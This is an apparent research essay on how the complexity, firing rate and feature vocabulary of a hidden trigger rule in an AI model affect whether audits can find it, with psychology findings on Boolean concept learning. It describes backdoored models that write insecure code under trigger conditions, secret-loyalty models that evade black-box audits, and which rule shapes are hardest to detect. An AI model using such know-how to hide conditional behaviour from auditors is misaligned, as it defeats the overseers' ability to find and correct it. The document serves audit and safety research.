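# How the complexity of a hidden decision rule affects whether an audit can find it

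## Hidden rules in AI models and what an audit must find out

An AI model can behave normally in nearly every conversation but differently under a particular combination of circumstances. The undisclosed condition that triggers the change is a *hidden rule*. It is a true-or-false function of features of the input, such as who the user is, what they ask about or how long the conversation has run. Someone may have trained the rule into the model on purpose, or it may have emerged unintentionally during training. An audit for hidden rules tries to find out whether a model has one and, if so, what it is.

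Released models already show conditional behaviour of this kind. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes programming tests on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. The model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, even though these had no bearing on the tasks. The Hacker News (2025) reports vulnerable code in 19% of cases without trigger words, and severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% when the prompt placed the model in an industrial control system based in Tibet. The trigger words only made insecure code more likely. Nearly three quarters of the answers under the Tibet prompt had no severe flaws, and a tester who read one of those would have noticed nothing. CrowdStrike found the pattern because its researchers had chosen to test those words.

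### A running example

A rule small enough to write out in full makes the difficulties easier to see. Suppose a model gives biased advice depending on three yes-or-no features of a conversation:

- A: the user says they work at an AI company
- R: the topic is regulation
- L: the conversation is longer than five turns

The example is invented, but its elements are plausible. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave test models separate behaviours that depended on Anthropic researchers, on AI legislation and on the growing length of a conversation.

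Three features allow eight kinds of conversation. The table shows what the model does in each of them under three different hidden rules.

| A: AI company | R: regulation | L: over five turns | One feature (A) | Conjunction of all three | Parity of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | normal | normal | normal |
| no | no | yes | normal | normal | biased |
| no | yes | no | normal | normal | biased |
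| no | yes | yes | normal | normal | normal |
| yes | no | no | biased | normal | biased |
| yes | no | yes | biased | normal | normal |
| yes | yes | no | biased | normal | normal |
| yes | yes | yes | biased | biased | biased |

A *conjunction* is true when all its conditions hold, so the second rule needs an AI-company employee, regulation and a long conversation together. A *disjunction* is true when at least one condition holds. With the same three features, every row except the first would read "biased". *Exclusive-or* is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. *Parity* extends exclusive-or to any number of features. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (Soloviev and Halpern, 2020) uses the standard definition, in which the formula is true exactly when an odd number of its variables are true. With three features that means one or all three,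 which is why the last row of the parity column reads "biased".

To compare the rules by complexity, count literals. A *literal* is one mention of a feature or of its negation, and the *Boolean complexity* of a rule is the number of literals in the shortest formula that expresses it. The one-feature rule has complexity 1 and the conjunction has complexity 3. Exclusive-or of A and R needs four literals, since "and", "or" and "not" can express it only as "A and not R, or R and not A". Parity of all three features needs ten:

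(A and ((R and L) or (not R and not L))) or (not A and ((R and not L) or (not R and L)))

These counts follow *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, a 2000 study by the psychologist Jacob Feldman that treats a rule as complex to the extent that it cannot be compressed. Any rule can be stated by listing the rows on which it is true. For the one-feature rule, that list has four rows of three literals each, twelve in all, and it shortens to the single literal A. The list for parity also has twelve literals, but it can be shortened only to ten. The count depends on the permitted operators. If exclusive-or is allowed as well as "and", "or" and "not", parity shortens to "A xor R xor L", which has three literals, the same as the conjunction. A complexity figure therefore means very little without a stated set of operators.

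### What an auditor can see

A *behavioural audit* uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Policy writers usually call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. A *mechanistic audit* uses the model's weights or its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes to produce an answer. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls this white-box access and adds a third category, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation and data. An auditor with access to the data who finds the training examples that taught the model a rule may be able to identify the rule by reading them, without testing the model or inspecting its internals.

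Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access to a model step by step, from the final output alone, to the numerical scores behind the output, to the last hidden layer of the network and on back to the first. How much each step helped depended on the task. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. For detecting lies by language models, the largest gain came when the auditor could first see a hidden layer. They did not test a search for a hidden condition, so we don't know which of these two tasks it more closely resembles. They also note how little access an auditor may get in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the only outside investigators were three researchers who worked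 for six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

Behavioural auditors also differ in what access they have. Some may have only a log of past conversations. Others can make *membership queries*, which means choosing an input and observing whether the hidden rule fires on it. For example, they can take a conversation that produced biased advice, change one feature and run it again.

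Researchers can grade an audit only if they know the right answer, so they build *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a particular unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the best-known case, a contest in which teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing which objective its trainers had given it.

### Detection and identification

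An audit can succeed in two ways. *Detection* means showing that a model has some hidden conditional behaviour. *Identification* means stating the condition correctly, so that the auditor can predict what the model will do on new inputs.

In the running example, an auditor can detect the bias in two tests and still identify the wrong rule after five. An auditor who suspects all three features might begin with the two extremes: a short chat about cooking with a member of the public, and a long conversation about regulation with an AI-company employee. The advice is normal in the first and biased in the second, as all three rules in the table predict. Next the auditor goes back to the biased conversation and removes the features one at a time. If the bias disappears only when the user stops mentioning an AI company, the one-feature rule fits. If it disappears every time, the results fit both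 the conjunction, which requires all three features at once, and parity. These two rules differ only on conversations with a single feature present, which this auditor never tried. The conjunction is the more obvious conclusion, but if the rule is actually parity, reporting a conjunction would be wrong on three of the eight rows.

An experiment by Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, gives reason to doubt that detection is simply the easier half of an audit. They trained a small language model to write secure code when its prompt described a single agent, and to insert a vulnerability when the prompt described a system of several cooperating agents. On programming tasks outside the training set, the model inserted vulnerabilities in almost every multi-agent episode and in no single-agent episode. A stronger AI model then audited the trained model by reading 36 unlabelled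 outputs per run, and did the same for an untouched copy of the original model.

| Auditor's finding | Trained model | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy is present | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| The trigger is the multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

The auditor's "yes" was almost uninformative because it said yes to nearly everything. Its statement of the condition distinguished the two models. The test was easy in that the sample contained outputs from both settings and the behaviour was almost all-or-nothing, and it covered only one trained model and one control. Still, the result shows that any claim of detection must include how often the same auditor flags clean models, because the number of models with hidden rules it flags can't be interpreted without that rate.

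### Complexity, firing rate and vocabulary

At least three properties can make a hidden rule hard to find, and published audits often vary more than one of them at a time. One of these properties is complexity, the length of the rule's formula.

The *firing rate* is the share of inputs on which the rule is true. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how much probability a behaviour carries under a specified prompt distribution. The distribution must be specified because a rule's firing rate depends on which inputs the model receives. If all eight rows of the table are equally likely, the conjunction fires on 1 input in 8, while parity fires on 4 in 8 despite its much longer formula. An auditor is therefore more likely to see parity fire. Ten random conversations would miss the conjunction about 26% of the time and parity about 0.1% of the time.

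Real traffic is less even. In a made-up example, one user in a thousand says they work at an AI company, one conversation in a hundred concerns regulation, one in five runs past five turns, and the three features are independent. The one-feature rule then fires once in a thousand conversations, the conjunction once in half a million, and parity in about 21%. Anyone would notice a model that gives biased advice in a fifth of conversations, but they would probably conclude that it goes wrong in long ones. That guess would match the parity rule on almost 99% of the traffic. All its errors would fall on conversations with AI-company employees or about regulation, which are the ones an auditor would most want to understand.

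The *feature vocabulary* is the set of input properties and logical operators the auditor can use to express a guess. Suppose this vocabulary lacks conversation length, and all eight rows are again equally likely. Under the conjunction, the model is biased in half of the conversations where an AI-company employee asks about regulation, and never otherwise, so the auditor has found most of the rule and knows that something is missing. Under parity, the model is biased half the time whatever the user's job and the topic, so the auditor has no pattern to follow up. The one-feature rule looks equally random to an auditor who lacks feature A, so a gap in the vocabulary can make the simplest rule in the table look like the most complex one.

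If the auditor has the right list of features, however, the rule's complexity may hardly matter. In the running example, eight reliable tests, one for each combination of the three features, identify which of the 256 possible rules the model follows. Long formulas become a problem when there are too many candidate features to test every combination. Twenty yes-or-no features already have more than a million combinations.

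Two audits of planted conjunctions suggest that an audit's success can depend heavily on what the auditor knows beforehand. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) altered models that predict stroke outcomes so that they underestimated the risk for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over a certain age and having a particular symptom. These subgroups covered 6% to 13% of patients, close to the 1 in 8 of the running example. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only query the model, but it had a list of all 25 inputs and a prompt that named the kinds of problem to look for, including a mispredicted subgroup. It found the planted subgroup in all 24 runs.

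The scoring was lenient by the standard of identification. Liu and Yang counted a subgroup as found if the reported and planted groups shared at least half of all the patients who were in one or both. In the running example, if the eight rows are equally likely, an auditor who reported "A and R" and missed L would score exactly half, which is enough to count.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also planted a behaviour with two conditions. Their models encouraged extreme action on behalf of one politician only when the user held views that were extreme and would benefit that politician. Five standard questioning techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what sort of user triggered the behaviour. Some techniques worked once the auditor knew the politician's name, but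 none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

Both planted conditions are short conjunctions, so formula length cannot explain the difference between 24 out of 24 and zero. Vocabulary is an obvious possible explanation, but there are others. A clinical model takes 25 numbers and returns one, while a language model accepts any text, and each of Lamerton and Roger's techniques had only 30 completions per model to work with.

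### Which property defeats which auditor

We need to know which of the three properties makes an audit fail, and for which kind of auditor. A low firing rate is the biggest obstacle for an auditor who reads random logs. Rarity may not matter to one who can choose inputs freely, provided the list of features to test includes the right ones. A mechanistic auditor may not need to make the rule fire if the model represents the condition in its activations, but would still have to recognise what that representation stands for.

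Research in psychology suggests that more complex rules will be harder to find. Feldman found that people have more difficulty learning a rule from examples as its Boolean complexity increases. The one-feature and parity rules of the running example correspond to the easiest and the hardest of six types of rule that psychologists have studied since the early 1960s. Theory supports the same prediction in at least one setting. Soloviev and Halpern prove that, when all inputs are equally likely, no formula over the same features takes more noisy tests to evaluate than parity. However, their agent already knows the formula and is unsure which features are present, while an auditor knows which features are present and must find the rule.

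The hypothesis that these findings predict which hidden rules resist audits is still being examined, and there is reason to doubt that it fully holds. Feldman's volunteers saw every positive and negative example, labeled, on one screen, and the examples differed in only three or four visible features. Because the volunteers could see the relevant features and didn't have to search for rare cases, only complexity made some rules harder to learn than others. An auditor of a deployed model has to guess which features matter and may be looking for a rule that fires once in half a million conversations.

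## Experiments on how people learn Boolean rules from examples

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published an experiment that changes only the rule, keeping rarity and the list of features constant. This makes it well suited to studying the effect of complexity on its own. Researchers have since repeated it with students, online workers, children and monkeys.

### Eight objects and six kinds of rule

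The experiment uses eight objects that differ in three two-valued features, for example size (large or small), colour (black or white) and shape (square or triangle). The experimenter assigns four of the eight to a category, and a volunteer has to learn which four. There are 70 ways to pick four objects out of eight, but only six differ in structure (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996, *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*). The others repeat those six with the features exchanged or their values reversed. Learning that the category is "the squares", for instance, is the same problem as learning that it is "the small ones".

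The table shows one example of each type. It follows the binary listing in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024), with sizes, colours and shapes in place of the digits.

| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large black square | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| small black square | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
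| large white square | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| small white square | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| large black triangle | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| small black triangle | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| large white triangle | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| small white triangle | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |

Type I is "squares". Type II is exclusive-or, so an object belongs if it is black or a triangle but not both, and its size is irrelevant. Types III, IV and V start from "squares" and replace the small white square with a triangle, which is different in each type. Type VI is parity, so an object belongs if it has an odd number of the properties large, black and square.

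Every column has exactly four "yes" entries, so each of the six rules is true of half the objects, and random guesses will be right about half the time on any of them. If people find one type harder than another, the reason can't be that its "yes" cases are rarer.

In the original study, volunteers classified the objects one at a time, and Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins counted the errors each person made before reaching a set standard of accuracy. Type I was easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult, and finally Type VI. This order held when people first met each type, but practice on earlier problems complicated the later results.

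The study had only six volunteers, a small sample for a result that so many theories have had to fit. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) therefore repeated it in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* with 120 students. Each student attempted two types, so 40 students attempted each type. On each trial, a computer showed an object, the student chose a category and the computer gave the right answer. All eight objects came up equally often. A student finished after four consecutive error-free runs through the eight objects, or after 400 trials.

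| Type | Features that matter | Mean error rate | Approximate errors per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1.0% | 4 |
| II | 2 | 3.2% | 13 |
| III | 3 | 6.1% | 24 |
| IV | 3 | 6.5% | 26 |
| V | 3 | 7.5% | 30 |
| VI | 3 | 14.3% | 57 |

The error rates look low because they cover all 400 trials, with every trial after a student had finished counted as correct. The last column converts the rates into numbers of errors. Types III, IV and V did not differ significantly from one another, but the other steps in the order were all significant. The order was the same for the first and second problems a student learned. Only 6 of the 240 attempts failed, four of them on Type VI.

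Rarity and vocabulary were constant across the types, but the number of features that matter changed along with formula length, from one in Type I to two in Type II and three in the rest. The cleanest evidence for an effect of complexity is therefore the gap between Type VI and Types III to V. All four types need all three features, yet students made about twice as many errors on Type VI, so the difference must come from how the features combine.

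### Simple rules with exceptions

Nosofsky and colleagues also recorded which objects students got wrong. In Type V, guessing that the category is "squares" gives the right answer for six of the eight objects. It fails for the small white square and the small white triangle, and students made the most errors on those two. In Types III and IV, students also made fewer errors on objects near the centre of a category than on those at its edge.

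The same thing happens when people see only some of the objects. In a classic task from 1978, learners see labels for 9 of 16 objects with four features each, and then classify all 16. Two one-feature rules each classify seven of the nine correctly, and together they misclassify four objects. In the human data that Marinescu and colleagues reproduce, people classified those four correctly 59% to 64% of the time and the other five 77% to 85% of the time, even though they had seen the labels for all nine. They seem to have relied partly on simple rules that fit most of the labels.

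An auditor who does this will report a rule close to the hidden one but get its exceptions wrong. If the exceptions are rare in ordinary traffic, the report will pass a spot check.

Trying harder may not help people find a rule. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) gave 418 online workers one of the six types to learn and offered a $10 bonus. Depending on the group, a perfect test score earned a 6%, 50% or 100% chance of the bonus. The size of the incentive didn't affect how well people discovered the rules, in this experiment or in four more. In a sixth experiment, where workers were given the rule and only had to apply it, higher stakes had a large effect on response times and a small one on performance. The tasks were short, so the results are weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do in a month. But they do suggest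 that concentrating harder on the same examples helps much less than having a better idea of what the rule might be.

### The uncertain position of exclusive-or

In Type II, the exclusive-or rule, no single feature helps a learner predict membership. Half the black objects belong to the category and so do half the triangles, so the learner has to consider colour and shape together. In Types III to V, at least one feature alone predicts membership better than chance. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins nevertheless found that people learned Type II more easily than Types III to V, the opposite of what was predicted by theories in which people generalise from one object to similar ones. They attributed this to people noticing that one feature is irrelevant and no longer attending to it.

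If that is right, the advantage should vanish when people can't easily attend to one feature at a time. Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this with 288 students and eight colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. Most people find it hard to judge a colour's saturation separately from its brightness. The order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, became I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Students made significantly more errors on Type II than on Types III and IV, but not significantly more than on Type V. They learned every type more slowly than students in the experiments with shapes, and Nosofsky and Palmeri acknowledge that some other difference between the studies might explain the results.

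*Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) reports that Type II is no longer easier than Type IV when the objects are harder to analyse into features. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) collects results from other learners. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than Types III to V. Children aged three, five and eight attempted only the first four types and did worst on Type II.

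Even adults looking at simple shapes do not reliably find exclusive-or (Type II) easier than Types III to V. Kurtz, Levering and colleagues (2013) reviewed the earlier studies and ran new ones. According to Pape and colleagues, Type II was no easier unless the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. The advantage also depends on the materials. *REFRESH*, a paper on how people judge similarity, describes three experiments in which Type II had an advantage only when size was the irrelevant feature. Two experiments elsewhere used the same features and found the advantage only when shape was irrelevant.

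Type I stays at the easy end of the difficulty order, and Type VI stays at the hard end wherever researchers tested it. The order of the types in between depends on who is learning, what they see and what the experimenter tells them to do. A prediction about audits would be unreliable if it relied on exclusive-or being easier than a rule with exceptions.

By analogy, an auditor might be able to find an exclusive-or of two features listed separately on the audit checklist, such as the user's employer and the topic. This could be much harder if the two features blend into one impression. For example, a reader may notice that a user sounds "professional" without asking whether the formality or the vocabulary gave that impression.

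### Feldman's 41 types

Six types are too few to test a general law about complexity. Feldman extended the set to 41, which covers every structurally distinct rule over three or four features with two, three or four positive cases. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Volunteers studied a screen of labelled examples for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the objects one at a time in random order and said whether each was a positive case. Their score was the proportion they got right.

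Scores fell as Boolean complexity rose. Complexity and the number of positive cases, which had a separate effect, together explained about half the variance in the scores. Feldman sorted the rule types into six families by number of features and number of positive cases, and the fit within a family ranged from very close (an R² of 0.98) to weak (0.37). Two of the families contained only three types each, so a close fit there is not strong evidence. Feldman attributes the unexplained variance to unknown strategies and processing factors, and notes that it was especially large for rules with four features. This weakens the case for extrapolating to audits, where four candidate features would be very few. In a commentary, *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important within a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise.

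For the original six types, Feldman gives complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the classic order of difficulty exactly. However, he found the shortest formulas by heuristic simplification, and two of them can be shortened further. The Type III example in the table is "large and square, or small and black", which has four literals. The Type IV example is "at least two of large, black and square". It needs five:

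(square and black) or (large and (square or black))

The shortest lengths for Types I to VI are therefore 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Type I still comes first and Type VI last, but Types II and III now tie, even though students in the experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues made nearly twice as many errors on Type III as on Type II. The obvious remaining difference is that Type II depends on two features and Type III on three, which is one reason psychologists have proposed rival measures of complexity.

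Feldman separated complexity from the number of positive cases by testing most of the types in two versions. He labelled the smaller group of objects "examples" in one version and the larger group in the other. Both versions divided the objects in the same way, and their shortest formulas were the same length. In every family he tested this way, people did better when the examples were the smaller group.

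An auditor who reads logs has more trouble finding a rule that rarely fires, but Feldman's volunteers could see all the cases, and they learned a rule more easily when few cases were positive. A low firing rate may therefore make a human auditor wait longer to see the rule fire, but make its condition easier to work out once there are enough examples. Only comparisons within a family support this conclusion, because Feldman gave people more time to study the families with more positive cases.

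### "And" is easier than "or"

Before Feldman, most research on logical rules used only two features, and its main finding was that people learn conjunctions more easily than disjunctions. Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021), in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, treat this as well established and cite a 1970 paper by the psychologist Lyle Bourne. Choi's dissertation, *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, is especially relevant to audits because Choi told people which features mattered and asked them only to learn how the features combined. Even with the features known, the rules differed in difficulty. Conjunction was still the easiest, and the hardest was the biconditional, the negation of exclusive-or, which is true when two features are both present or both absent.

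Literal counts do not explain why "and" should be easier than "or", because "A and R" and "A or R" have two literals each. Feldman's explanation is that the two rules have the same structure with the labels reversed. Of the four possible combinations of two features, "A and R" is true for one and "A or R" is true for three. The one combination that makes "A or R" false is itself described by a conjunction, "not A and not R". On this account, people prefer "and" because they prefer a small set of positive cases.

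If Feldman is right, an auditor investigating a model that misbehaves in most conversations might do better to ask when it behaves normally, since the answer could be a short conjunction of conditions.

In all these experiments, only one reasonably simple rule fitted the examples, whereas several will often fit an auditor's sample. Abriola and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment with 100 online workers. Each object was a box containing six symbols, one from each of six pairs, which makes 64 possible boxes. In the first trial, people saw 12 boxes that belonged to the category and 12 that didn't. A conjunction of two symbols fitted all 24 boxes, and so did a disjunction of two other symbols.

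The conjunction accepts 16 of the 64 boxes and the disjunction accepts 48. The two rules disagree about all 40 boxes that people did not see, so someone who had learned the examples perfectly could still be wrong about most of the 64. Abriola and colleagues asked people to classify unseen boxes to find out which rule they had in mind. They had predicted in their preregistration that most people would arrive at the conjunction.

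In another trial, a two-literal conjunction and a rule that needs eight literals again both fitted everything on the screen, and nobody used the longer rule. After a pair of symbols had proved useful, people also tended to explain the next category with the same pair.

If an auditor has an incomplete sample, a short false rule can fit all of it, leaving the auditor no reason to look for the long true one. For an audit, this may be a more serious effect of complexity than slow learning. A student in the 1961 design who had the wrong idea about a Type VI rule soon found out, because the next few objects contradicted it. An auditor who has just traced one model's behaviour to the user's employer may also be too quick to look for the same cause in the next model.

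### Rules that compare one object with another

All the rules so far classify each object by its own features alone. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) tested a much wider range. Their volunteers learned a made-up adjective, such as "wudsy", by choosing which objects it described in sets of one to five, and they saw the correct answers after each set. The objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only propositional logic, which combines features using operators such as "and", "or", "not" and exclusive-or. The other 78 also needed quantifiers, such as "all" or "there is", because whether an object counted depended on the rest of its set. Examples are "the only blue object" and "the same shape as a yellow object".

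Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) report the human results in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, a study that gave language models the same task. About 22 people worked on each list of examples, which contained 25 sets and around 75 objects.

| Kind of rule | Accuracy over the whole list | Accuracy in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional (34 rules) | 85.8% | 93.2% |
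| With quantifiers (78 rules) | 73.7% | 79.2% |

In the last quarter of the task, people classified 93% of objects correctly under propositional rules and 79% under rules with quantifiers. The 79% may overstate how well they had learned the quantifier rules, because GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, reached 71% on such rules in a shorter version of the task, where people reached 75%.

The comparison is less controlled than the one between the six types, because Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman chose their rules for theoretical interest and did not match their firing rates. For example, "the only blue object" must fire less often than "blue", so some of the gap could be due to rarity. Still, rules of this kind are easy to imagine in a language model, because a conversation is a sequence of messages much as a set is a collection of objects. A model might change its behaviour when the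 latest question is the only one about regulation, or when it is longer than every earlier question. If an auditor's checklist records only whether a conversation mentions regulation and whether it is long, no formula built from those two entries can express either condition, however many literals it uses.

The volunteers also had to describe the rules they were using. According to Loo and colleagues, the original researchers found these descriptions much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying, and did not analyse them. Almost all the results in this literature are scores for sorting objects correctly, but an auditor has to write the condition down. A person can get good at predicting what a model will do and still be unable to say why, and an audit that relied on such a person could not report the condition.

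### What the laboratory supplies and an audit does not

The volunteers in these experiments knew that there was a rule to find, so the results apply to identifying a rule, not to detecting that one exists. They also knew which features the rule could use. Three visible features produce only eight objects, so someone who can't find the rule can memorise the answers. Osborn Popp and colleagues say that people have to memorise Type VI categories because no simple rule based on the features describes them. The 57 errors per student on Type VI may therefore reflect the difficulty of memorising eight answers rather than of discovering parity. Memorising is impossible with twenty candidate features, so the experiments probably understate how much harder parity would be for a human auditor to find than a one-feature rule.

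Every label in these experiments was also correct, so a volunteer who thought the category was "squares" could drop that idea after one counterexample. With a probabilistic rule like the one CrowdStrike found, one normal answer proves little. Suppose the model in the running example gives biased advice in 30% of the conversations where its hidden rule is true, and never otherwise. An auditor who tested one of those conversations nine times would still have about a 4% chance of seeing no biased advice. Testing all eight rows that thoroughly takes 72 tests, compared with eight if the model were consistent. The 1961 design and its replications do not show whether such noise impairs the learning of complex rules more than simple ones, because none of them included noise.

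Finally, the experimenter chose the examples. In the replication by Nosofsky and colleagues, all eight objects appeared equally often, so volunteers saw each exception to a tempting simple rule as often as any other object. Someone reading a log may wait a very long time for an exception. An auditor who queries the model must think of a test that would reveal one, and tests chosen with the wrong rule in mind may never expose the mistake.

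## Competing ways to measure a rule's complexity

To predict that complex rules resist audits, we need a way to measure a rule's complexity. One seemingly objective measure is the number of literals in the rule's shortest formula. The correct counts for the six types fit the human results less well than Feldman's original counts did, and psychologists have proposed several other measures.

### The shortest formulas for the six types

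Merging objects that differ in only one feature shortens the twelve-literal list of a category's four objects. For example, the large black square and the small black square merge into "black and square", because size makes no difference. In the table, "white" stands for "not black", "triangle" for "not square" and "small" for "not large", so each of these words counts as one literal.

| Type | What merges | Shortest formula | Literals |
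|---|---|---|---|
| I | all four objects | square | 1 |
| II | two separate pairs | (black and square) or (white and triangle) | 4 |
| III | two separate pairs | (large and square) or (small and black) | 4 |
| IV | three overlapping pairs | (square and black) or (large and (square or black)) | 5 |
| V | two overlapping pairs, with one object left over | (square and (large or black)) or (small and white and triangle) | 6 |
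| VI | nothing | (large and ((black and square) or (white and triangle))) or (small and ((white and square) or (black and triangle))) | 10 |

The formulas for Types II, III and V can't be any shorter. In a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not", a feature mentioned once can push the answer in only one direction, so a feature that works in both directions needs at least two mentions. In Type II, painting a white object black brings it into the category if it is a square and removes it if it is a triangle. Colour and shape therefore need two mentions each. In Type III only size works in both directions, so the minimum is two mentions of size and one each of colour and shape, or four in total. In Type V all three features work in both directions, so the minimum is six. This argument gives too low a minimum for Types IV and VI, but *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird,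 lists the same totals for all six types.

Feldman missed the shorter formulas for Types III and IV because he simplified by taking out common factors. He reduced both types to the form "the squares except the small white one, plus one triangle". Type V has the same form, so the three types tied, but Type V has no shorter formula. In Type III, however, the extra triangle and one of the squares are both small and black, so a single term can describe them together.

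Vigo (2006), in *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts*, used a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard technique for simplifying logical formulas. The procedure finds all possible mergers before choosing a set that covers the category. The shorter formulas no longer predicted how people rank the six types by difficulty. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, adds that 9 of Feldman's 41 original values were not minimal. Feldman's later catalogue of 253 rules needed 148 corrections.

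Besides tying Types II and III, the correct counts separate Types III, IV and V, which adults usually find about equally hard. Even in the original fit, formula length explained less than it seemed to. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the number of positive cases accounted for almost 20 of the roughly 50 percentage points of variance that Feldman explained.

Feldman's longer formulas may have fitted better because they resemble the rules people use. Volunteers in a later experiment used rules that were not minimal, starting with a simple rule and adding exceptions. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird asked people to describe which positions of three switches turned on a light, only 2% of the descriptions were minimal formulas. If auditors do the same, the length of their own description of a rule may predict how hard they find it better than the length of the shortest possible description.

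### What happens when exclusive-or is allowed

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to restrict formulas to "and", "or" and "not". Adding exclusive-or cuts parity (Type VI) to three literals, as in the running example, and two other types also get much shorter:

- Type II becomes "black xor triangle", with two literals.
- Type V becomes "square xor (small and white)", with three.

Types III and IV still need four and five literals. Parity, by far the hardest type for students, now needs the same number as Type V and fewer than Types III and IV. Literal counts therefore predict human difficulty only if the allowed operators exclude one that people find hard to use.

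Experiments can test which operators belong on the list. In *Beyond Boolean logic*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2010) compared several languages richer than Boolean logic by how well they predicted people's answers. Kemp's *Quantification and the language of thought* presents evidence that people generalise over objects ("every object is red") more readily than over features ("the objects match on some feature").

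Ordinary language also contains shortcuts that Boolean formulas lack. In the switch experiments, one rule turned the light on when all three switches were on or all three were off. People found this rule easy because "all on or all off" is a short phrase, even though its Boolean formula takes six literals and every theory Goodwin and Johnson-Laird considered predicted that it would be hard.

### Counting regularities, models and uncertainty

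Feldman's own replacement for literal counts is *algebraic complexity*. Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, explain it in terms of regularities, which are statements true of every object in a category. "If it is black, it is not a triangle" is a regularity of Type II. Its degree, K, is the number of conditions before the conclusion, here one. The measure takes the smallest set of regularities that defines the category, counts how many there are of each degree (λ_K) and adds them up with weights (w_K) that rise with the degree:

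algebraic complexity = Σ w_K λ_K

For rules with three features, the version Vigo sets out gives regularities of degree 0, 1 and 2 weights of −½, 0 and ½. Type I has one regularity of degree 0 ("it is not a triangle") and scores −½. Type II has two of degree 1 and scores 0. Parity has four of degree 2, such as "if it is large and black, it is not a triangle", and scores 2. An auditor could notice a regularity of degree 1 by looking at two features at a time, but every regularity in parity involves all three.

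Algebraic complexity explains about half the variance in Feldman's data. Unlike literal counts, it extends easily to features with more than two values. Aitkin and Feldman tested 14 students on categories of objects with three possible colours and three possible shapes. Scores fell as complexity rose, but complexity explained only 6% of the variance for one family of categories and 11% for the other. These were individual students' scores, so some of the remaining variance comes from differences between people.

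Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose counting *mental models*, the separate possibilities a person has to keep in mind. They start with the objects in the category and drop any feature that makes no difference given the values of the others. The number of possibilities left is the predicted difficulty. Type III reduces from four objects to two possibilities, "large square" and "small and black". None of parity's features can be dropped, so it stays at four.

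The number of models explains 57% of the variance across Feldman's 76 test rules, which are his 41 types plus the reversed versions of 35 of them. That is about 8 points more than algebraic complexity explains, and 15 points more than Vigo's structural complexity, under which a category is simpler if more of its objects remain members when one feature changes. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird were testing their own theory, and they report that algebraic complexity explains some variance that the number of models does not. Their measure also rates Types II and III as equally complex, at two models each.

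Pape and colleagues break that tie by measuring, in bits, how uncertain a learner would still be about an object's category after finding out none, one, two or all of its features, and adding up the results. In Type II, knowing the colour and shape removes all uncertainty, while knowing the size and colour removes none. For a learner who always picks the most informative features, the total is 2 bits for Type II and 2.31 for each of Types III, IV and V. For a learner who picks features blindly, the average total for Type II is 2.67 bits, higher than for any type except parity. These averages give the order Nosofsky and Palmeri found in their experiment with colours.

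An auditor who doesn't know which features matter is closer to the blind learner, and may have more trouble finding an exclusive-or rule than a rule with exceptions.

### Rules with prior probabilities

In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) treat learning as calculating which rule is most probable given the examples. Their model, Rational Rules, gives every possible rule a prior probability, which is its probability before the learner sees any examples.

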